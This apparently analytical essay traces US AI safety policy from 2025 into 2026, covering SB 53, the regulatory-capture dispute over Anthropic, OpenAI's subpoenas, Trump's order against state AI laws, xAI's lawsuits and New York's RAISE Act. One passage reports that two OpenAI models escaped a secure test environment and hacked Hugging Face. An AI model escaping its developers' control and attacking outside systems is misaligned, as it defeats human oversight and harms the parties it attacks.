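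Some safety advocates had adapted their language to the new administration. Van Beek, a former adviser to Senate majority leader John Thune, presented loss of control over AI as a threat to "the presidency" and asked for AI free from ideological agendas. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund organized its advice around nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. Safety advocates also disagreed with one another. Brakel (2025), policy director at the Future of Life Institute, used an April talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, to accuse Anthropic, DeepMind and Microsoft of lobbying in ways that did not match their public statements about safety.

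### Reactions

Many safety advocates had expected much worse. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* quoted ARI's Brad Carson, who called the plan "cautiously promising", and reported that Marc Andreessen also supported it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, wrote that the proposals were "far superior to the rhetoric". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* praised the sections on evaluation, biosecurity and interpretability but raised concerns about the pressure on states and that exporting American AI could spread dangerous abilities.

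Anthropic welcomed the plan the same day in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, but regretted the lack of rules requiring developers to publish information about their safety tests. It preferred a single national standard but opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act. It also objected to the administration's recent decision to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Anthropic had asked the administration to control.

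Business groups were happier with the plan. In October, Richards (2025) told Kratsios that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly supported it, and OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was pleased with the plan's emphasis on chips, data, talent and energy.

The harshest critics were mostly people concerned with other areas of AI policy. Stella (2025), writing for the consumer group Public Knowledge in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, complained that the plan gave technology companies free rein and eliminated protections against discrimination, though she credited its work on evaluation and interpretability. Democrats in Congress argued that an "anti-woke" test was not neutral. Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had opposed the moratorium, objected to the pressure on states and to the water that data centers use.

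One complaint about catastrophic risk came from the right. AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* noted that the plan did not discuss artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) or superintelligence. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute similarly told Transformer that the plan missed an opportunity to discuss loss of control.

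### Did the plan oppose safety work?

The administration seems to have objected mainly to the vocabulary of AI safety and to regulation. None of the AI Action Plan's 30 section headings contains the word "safety", but one section covers the national security risks of frontier models, which the plan says might appear "in the near future". In June, officials renamed the testing office instead of closing it, and they then gave it more to do. They also proposed research that safety advocates consider central to their field, and a binding rule on synthetic DNA.

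The counterargument is that regulation was a large part of what safety advocates meant by safety work. Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model gives useful advice on making a dangerous virus. Biden's reporting rule, which the Commerce Department never finalized, would have required the company to report those results to the government if the model was large enough. Under the plan, CAISI would learn of them only if the company chose to share them or let CAISI test the model. Transformer similarly argued that the proposed evaluations are of little use if companies don't have to take part. The plan also put financial pressure on the states, which were still the advocates' main hope for binding rules.

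The first case fits more of the text, but the disagreement was about policy as well as wording. The administration accepted safety research and voluntary testing but refused to impose duties on frontier model developers. The plan's most hostile provisions targeted diversity policies, misinformation and the FTC's enforcement record, which had little to do with safety advocates.

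## Autumn 2025: the White House accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture

On September 29, 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, giving safety advocates the kind of state law they had failed to get in 2024. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) said the law would protect the public and help the industry grow. Two weeks later, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and blamed it for a wave of state regulation.

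### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models. Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency about safety, and Scott Wiener based SB 53 on it.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any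 risk assessments for models they use internally.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

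Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. Their report on a new model can be little more than contact details, a release date, the supported languages and formats, and the intended uses. Like large developers, they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also must not retaliate against safety employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Only large developers can incur the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them.

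Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not forbid the release of dangerous models or require audits, an off-switch or identity checks on cloud customers, and its penalties are much lower. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators also narrowed SB 53 itself in response to objections. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and limited most of the reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

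### Supporters and opponents

The state Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters, which also included labor unions, the University of California and many safety groups. The bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the Secure AI Project and the youth group Encode.

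Several trade associations opposed the bill, including the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, as CPO Magazine reported. But after Newsom signed it, a Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups and risked "entrenching the biggest players", according to Fortune (2025).

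OpenAI's position was harder to classify. In August its head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it had agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards, according to The Decoder. But under OpenAI's proposal, a voluntary testing agreement would have been enough to satisfy California, even if it did not require the company to publish anything. The final law went only a small way in that direction, letting the Office of Emergency Services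 accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict.

### Clark, Sacks and Amodei

On October 13 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay titled "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*) and described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" (quoted in 404 Media). Clark argued that developers grow these systems more than they build them and do not fully understand the results. He wanted companies to be open about their work and to listen to people's concerns.

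Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, then praised the company as "one of the good guys" (Fortune).

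Amodei (2025) answered at length on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed to Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, its praise for the AI Action Plan and its support for building more power plants. He said the company preferred a federal standard but would not wait for Congress, and that SB 53 exempted start-ups, which were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also denied that Anthropic's models were unusually biased to the left, citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Anthropic's critics had evidently combined safety with "woke AI", as Cruz had done in 2024.

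Sacks had some grounds for linking Anthropic to state regulation, because the company had lobbied against the moratorium and supported SB 53. But calling it "principally responsible" was a large exaggeration. Most state AI laws did not concern frontier safety, and Anthropic had asked California to weaken SB 1047. Sacks had also backed the moratorium months before Clark's essay, so the essay could not have caused his opposition to state laws, though it may have prompted him to single out Anthropic that week.

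The quarrel worried Anthropic enough that Amodei went to Washington in December to meet administration officials and senators from both parties. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, described the visit as an attempt to mend relations with the White House.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI was also suspicious of the people behind AI safety campaigns. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin described the episode in a public thread on October 10. Goldman (2025) reported on the thread and OpenAI's response in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

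The subpoena was part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded all his private communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had in practice asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

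Kwon replied that Encode's brief and its partly undisclosed funding raised legitimate questions. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He said subpoenas and their delivery by a sheriff were normal in litigation. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode refused to hand over any documents and, by October 10, had heard nothing more.

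OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask who paid for a brief filed against it, but much less reason to ask for every message about a California bill that was not at issue in the lawsuit. Those messages might have revealed cooperation with a competitor, but asking about money would have been a more direct test, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered. Calvin also had a stake, since Encode sponsored SB 53, but he spoke out only after Newsom had signed the bill. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company to engage with SB 53 more constructively.

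Like Sacks, OpenAI treated safety advocacy as a possible cover for a competitor's interests, but neither the subpoenas nor his post provided evidence that it was one.

### The argument for capture

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, often to keep out new competitors. A rule that earns a few companies a great deal may cost each member of the public very little, so only the companies organize.

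Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 why such rules also attract sincere supporters. Baptists favored bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers liked the bans because they shut down legal competitors for a day. In Andreessen's 2023 essay, the Baptists were people who truly believed AI was dangerous, and the bootleggers were executives who would profit from rules protecting them from start-ups and open-source developers. He also counted people paid to spread alarm about AI as likely bootleggers.

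The argument as applied to Anthropic is that large companies promote the fears that persuade legislators to pass safety rules, and that these rules serve the companies by holding back smaller rivals. The rules would do this by imposing fixed costs, such as salaries for people who test models and write reports, which large companies can spread over more revenue.

OpenAI itself accepted the first two steps of the argument. Lehane's letter asked California to exempt small developers from requirements "that larger companies are in a better position to bear". The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the rules apply to the smaller rivals.

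### A worked example

Suppose two developers train models above the 10^26 threshold. One has $7 billion in annual revenue, about Anthropic's rate in October 2025, and the other has $70 million. Suppose also, for illustration, that testing models, writing a safety plan and sending the required reports costs a developer $7 million a year, and that the basic report for smaller developers costs $70,000.

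| Rule | Large developer's cost | Small developer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties for both | $7 million (0.1% of revenue) | $7 million (10% of revenue) |
| SB 53's two levels of duties | $7 million (0.1% of revenue) | $70,000 (0.1% of revenue) |

If both developers had the full duties, compliance would cost the small one 100 times as large a share of its revenue, as the capture argument predicts. The revenue threshold removes that difference. A start-up that trains no frontier model pays nothing. The same appears to be true of a start-up that adapts another company's model, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses itself. Trade associations wanted the text to make this clearer.

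When the small developer's revenue passes the $500 million threshold, its annual cost jumps from $70,000 to $7 million, or about 1.4 percent of revenue. That share is 14 times the large developer's but probably too small to stop a growing company. If the full duties cost $70 million a year instead, the share would be 14 percent, which could do serious damage. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) estimates only the state's costs, including about $2 million a year for eight staff at California's Department of Justice, so it does not settle which figure is closer.

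Established companies have another advantage. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. The law therefore adds little to those companies' costs, while a newcomer that grows past $500 million in revenue may have to develop these practices from scratch.

Future legislators could also lower the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, and according to the law's findings, smaller companies' models may someday need more legislation. Andreessen Horowitz therefore has some reason to worry about later laws, but the text of SB 53 offers little support for McCune's claim that it would squeeze out start-ups.

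### Which companies wanted the law

Brookings estimated that SB 53's main duties applied to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Only Anthropic publicly backed the bill before it passed. Most large developers gave little sign that they saw SB 53 as protection from competitors, and the same had been true of SB 1047.

Some of the bill's opponents wanted a law that would have fitted the capture argument better. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that SB 53 let small developers off, arguing that a small company could also build a dangerous model and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also asked for a 60-day period to correct violations without a penalty. Newsom's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. If legislators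 had followed this advice without reducing the duties, small developers would have borne the costs in the first row of the table.

Anthropic did influence the threshold. Amodei wrote that the company had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption, which supports Sacks's claim that it was shaping state law. But a company that wanted to use the law against start-ups would have been unlikely to ask legislators to exempt them. Anthropic has since announced that Cuéllar, one of the working group's leaders, will join the company. This will make some critics suspicious, but his group's report had disagreed with Anthropic on the question of company size.

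Amodei's other argument is weaker. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers. But those customers mostly buy access to models, and Anthropic could want them to thrive while still benefiting if start-ups that train competing frontier models failed.

A narrower version of the charge is more plausible, because a company can gain from a rule that makes its large rivals pay for something it already does. Anthropic told legislators that, without SB 53, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The law prevents Google or OpenAI from saving money this way, which helps Anthropic's business and also helps the public if those programs reduce real risks. This advantage does not harm start-ups, so it would not justify Sacks's main complaint.

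### Sincere belief and commercial gain

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. He noted that the charge of regulatory capture was convenient for accelerationists in the White House and for some of Anthropic's competitors. He quoted the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who also believed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned, but considered the company hypocritical for continuing to build the technology it warned about and benefiting from presenting safety as a problem.

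Sincerity weakens the accusation of "fear-mongering", which implies that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to make money. But it does not disprove the capture argument, because Yandle's Baptists were sincere too and the bootleggers still profited. To show that SB 53 was capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, Sacks would have needed evidence that Anthropic deliberately sought provisions that helped the company at the public's expense. The two parts of his post that Bloomberg reported made the accusation without giving such evidence.

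Another test of the regulatory capture theory came in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The previous month, two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and to make companies monitor for serious incidents while they are still training and evaluating models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that, according to the company, such measures had caused it "great cost and delays" and required considerable computing power.

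Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these requirements could become a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones, but that the protections might still be necessary. The requirements would reach smaller companies only if SB 53's revenue threshold changed. The cost of monitoring is also only partly fixed, because a company that trains more models has more to monitor. But the proposal could still benefit OpenAI, since it had already done much of the engineering and its large competitors might not have.

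A cynic could say that OpenAI opposed regulation when it was a burden and supported it once the company had already taken on that burden. It is just as plausible that the hack changed some minds there. Either explanation would account for the request, so the request alone is not enough to tell which is true.

### Applying the test to preemption

Companies that want federal law to override state AI laws also have something to gain, and they make much the same argument about fixed costs. McCune warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that start-ups could not afford to navigate. Yet Microsoft and Meta, which can afford many lawyers, were among the moratorium's strongest supporters.

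They also appealed to fear, but of China rather than AI. Lehane told Newsom that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, and asked him to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had slowed California's aerospace industry. This fear may be as sincere as Clark's, and it helps OpenAI as much as Clark's helps Anthropic.

A start-up that sells hiring software in many states could save a good deal if Congress overrode laws like Colorado's, but it would save nothing if Congress overrode SB 53, which does not apply to it. Most of the savings from removing SB 53 would go to the five to eight large developers it covers, so helping start-ups is a poor reason to include frontier safety laws in a federal ban on state AI laws.

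OpenAI's proposal to Newsom has a similar problem. It would have rewarded companies that already had the required agreements, and OpenAI boasted of being among the first to sign them. Lehane's public reason was that federal agencies can run tests with classified information and expertise that a state lacks. This is a serious argument for federal testing, but not for excusing participating companies from publishing their safety plans.

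The motives of companies seeking preemption deserve at least as much suspicion as Anthropic's, since removing a useful rule can also be capture. But a motive does not prove capture in either case, and by October 2025 Congress had not overridden any state AI law. The companies had won a smaller form of preemption in California, where SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

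## December 2025 onward: the order against state AI laws and its enforcement

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act. President Trump publicly urged them to do it. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, so leaders often attach measures that might fail on their own. But unlike the budget bill that had carried the moratorium, the defense bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Republican governors such as Sarah Huckabee Sanders and Florida's Ron DeSantis objected. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill was the wrong place for the measure and that he would look for another. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, called the attempt even less successful than the moratorium.

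The White House had begun preparing an alternative before the attempt failed. A draft order dated November 19 was titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* reports that the draft already contained the two main parts of the final order, a Justice Department task force and a review of state laws. On December 11, Trump signed the final version, which omitted the draft's criticism of SB 53.

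### What the order directs

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The order does not define "onerous," but the list had to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

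Under Section 5, states with a listed law would lose "non-deployment" funds from the $42 billion broadband program, meaning money for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their own discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money.

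Section 6 of the order required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This section is the closest in subject to SB 53, which is largely a disclosure law. Section 7 required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Section 8 required two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

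The order's exemptions for child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI appear only in section 8. They limit what the advisers may propose to Congress, but not which laws the task force may challenge, according to the text in the Federal Register. Many people read them more broadly. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, describes the order as exempting child-safety measures from its whole approach to preemption. The White House encouraged this reading by saying it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children (Fortune, 2026).

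| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed; still unpublished on April 29 |
| Notice on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Penalties depend on the Commerce list |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Deadline depends on the Commerce list |
| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed version published July 1 |
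| Proposal for Congress | None | Framework released in March |

Commerce's delay mattered because, under the order, Commerce was to identify suitable state laws for the task force to challenge. Partly for that reason, the task force had filed no lawsuits when the law firm Baker Botts (2026) reviewed the approaching March deadlines. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, confirmed on April 29 that Commerce had still not released its list. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block had expected the list to name the broadest laws in Colorado and California. California had the most at stake because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

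### Can the administration displace state laws without Congress?

Critics most often object that only Congress can displace state law. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that it "cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced", and Trump's order could not give the agency that power. The same problem affects the broadband money, because agencies generally may not attach grant conditions that Congress did not authorize. Under the order, states should lose the funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

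The objection does not rule out the task force's challenges, however, because most of the legal theories used against state AI laws are based on the Constitution and do not depend on an act of Congress.

The order's first theory is that state laws interfere with interstate commerce. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made this argument when it sued Colorado. It said the state's law applied to any AI system that affected a single Colorado resident, wherever it was built, and might force xAI to retrain its models for the whole country. This is a real burden, but after *National Pork Producers*, a burden on businesses elsewhere is not enough to defeat a state law.

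The argument that existing federal regulations preempt state laws is weaker for this administration. It requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state one, and the federal government has few binding rules on AI models. For example, Trump had canceled Biden's reporting requirement for frontier developers, so that requirement could not override California's.

The free-speech theory covers laws that affect what a model tells its users and laws that make companies publish information. The second part is the more serious threat to SB 53. The Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their products. California could argue that a developer's safety plan and test results are information of this kind. A developer could reply that its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is an opinion on a disputed question. In 2024, a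 federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Musk's social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation.

Another California case may test this part of the theory. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. The trial judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and by late April xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, which had ruled for X. A ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could help a company challenge SB 53.

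### Colorado's law and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and business users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that played a substantial part in important decisions. Discrimination included unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment, so a company might be liable for a system that disadvantaged a group without anyone intending it. Business users also had to assess the systems' effects every year. The law made an exception for systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

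xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing that the law violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied people equal protection. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, and the court agreed. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the department relied only on equal protection, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee that a state will not discriminate between people without adequate justification. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) quoted Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its civil rights division, who said that laws forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal.

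Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and an employer's software recommends interviews for 50 of the men and 30 of the women. To avoid a discrimination claim, the developer adjusts the software to recommend 40 of each. Ten men lose an interview, and ten women gain one, because of their sex. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law effectively compels this kind of discrimination, and that its exception for diversity openly permits it.

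The argument about the exception is more direct, because the exception is in the text of the law. The argument about compulsion assumes that developers would respond to the law by equalizing results across groups. A developer might instead find that its software penalizes gaps in employment, which are more common among women and may not predict performance, and could remove that factor for everyone without considering any applicant's sex. Colorado required reasonable care rather than equal results, though a nervous company might still choose equal results as the safest defense.

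None of this applies to SB 53, which does not mention race, sex or discrimination. The department's complaint was also narrow partly because it joined the lawsuit under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the attorney general enter equal protection cases of general public importance. Cooper and colleagues noted that the department's press statement did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force. They also noted that the complaint did not discuss the law's effects on other states, although interstate commerce was the first legal ground in Trump's order. But the complaint cited the administration's AI policy, so the case was part of the campaign against state laws.

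Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce Colorado's law against xAI for the time being, and on April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides had requested, according to HR Dive (2026). The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that xAI was to file any new request or complaint within 28 days after Colorado finished its regulations or replaced the law.

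In May the Colorado legislature replaced its AI law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the new law as much narrower and more business-friendly, with an emphasis on notifying consumers instead of managing "high-risk" systems. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged and might leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

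The administration got much of what it wanted, but its lawsuit was probably not the main reason. Governor Jared Polis and Weiser had expressed doubts about the original law, and legislators had already postponed it while they argued over amendments. Polis published his proposal for a replacement in March, before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have helped legislators finally agree, since it gave them another reason not to let the old law take effect on June 30.

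### The FTC's proposal on ideology in AI

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, almost four months late. The commission argues that AI companies lead customers to expect models that try to answer accurately and do what users want. A company that secretly steers a model toward an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving them. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the commission distinguishes such steering from mistakes caused by the technology's limits. A company can avoid liability by telling customers what it has done, but a sentence buried in its terms of service may not be enough.

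The statement applies this theory to Colorado. In the hiring example, the employer might believe the software recommends the applicants most likely to do the job well. If the developer had quietly changed the results to avoid liability under state law, the FTC could accuse it of deceiving the employer. The developer could not defend itself by saying that Colorado law had forced it to change them. The FTC (2026) said that a state law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

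The words "to the extent" leave open whether any conflict exists. The developer in the example could tell the employer about the adjustment and satisfy both governments. Moriarty, who once advised an FTC chair, concluded that the commission could rely only on obstacle preemption, the theory that federal law overrides a state law that frustrates what Congress meant to achieve. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had called that theory "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Arnold & Porter made the best argument for the commission, which is that some adjustments may be too complicated for a company to explain fully, so state pressure to make them would tend to produce deception. That argument could justify overriding a particular state law only if it were true of that law.

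By July, Colorado had already repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination that the FTC's proposal discussed, according to States Newsroom's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The FTC argued that the replacement law raised similar concerns because developers might still be liable for discrimination by their customers. It did not answer when reporters asked whether any current state or city laws violated federal law.

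The proposal could expose AI companies to more federal regulation. Moriarty thought a later commission could use the same reasoning against a company whose chatbot secretly favored advertisers or misused personal data. EFF objected that the FTC would judge which answers were accurate enough, and that its vague standards would help officials pressure companies informally. Comments on the proposal closed on July 31, but it was not yet final policy. Even when final, a policy statement explains how an agency intends to enforce the law and does not create a binding rule.

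### Minnesota's "nudification" ban

Minnesota's law bans AI tools that turn ordinary pictures of real people into realistic nude images, and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricted free speech. Minnesota answered that it had written the law narrowly to stop people from spreading sexual images of others without their consent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

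In August the Justice Department sided with xAI in a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in a case without becoming a party (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A ban on fake nude images has little to do with ideological bias, and it protects children as well as adults. The filing is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would leave consumer and child protection alone. It did not violate the order, however, because the order's child-safety exemption limits only the proposal to Congress.

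Despite the federal support, the judge denied xAI an injunction on September 4, letting Minnesota enforce the ban while the case continued. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of the two sides' interests weighed heavily in the state's favor. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on the lack of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay in suing until nearly three months after the state enacted the law. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to whether the free-speech argument will eventually succeed. xAI appealed the same day.

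In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, this one to coordinate the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### New York's RAISE Act

Just over a week after Trump signed his order, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, signed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, targets catastrophic risks from frontier models. The legislature had passed it in June 2025. One of its sponsors, Alex Bores, was by then running for Congress.

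Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to amend it, and they passed the amendments early in 2026. Like SB 1047, the original text would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition and replaced most of the bill with requirements close to California's.

| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
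|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
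| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million |

New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the New York law while asking for federal legislation.

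The California and New York laws overlap, which weakens the argument that a patchwork of state rules justifies overriding frontier safety laws. A developer that publishes a safety plan for California will have done much of what New York requires. The two reporting deadlines differ, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. Future states might impose requirements that conflict, and that possibility is a better reason for a national standard than anything in the first two laws.

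Trump's order did not stop Hochul from signing the bill, and there is little reason to think it caused the amendments. She and the legislature could have weakened the bill for the same reasons that Newsom had rejected SB 1047 and accepted SB 53, including pressure from companies and a wish to keep their business.

### Which laws became targets

The Justice Department's two court filings, the FTC's proposal and xAI's three lawsuits did not challenge SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In California, xAI sued over AB 2013, the law on training data, but not SB 53, although both took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers have less to gain from challenging SB 53, since it mostly requires what several of them already do, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect.

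On this evidence, the order looks like part of a campaign against "woke AI" that had little to do with catastrophic risk. But the court cases are an imperfect guide to the administration's priorities. In both, the Justice Department backed a challenge that xAI had started, and Musk, who had supported SB 1047, had his own reasons for choosing those laws. The department could also make an equal protection argument against Colorado's law that it could not use against SB 53.

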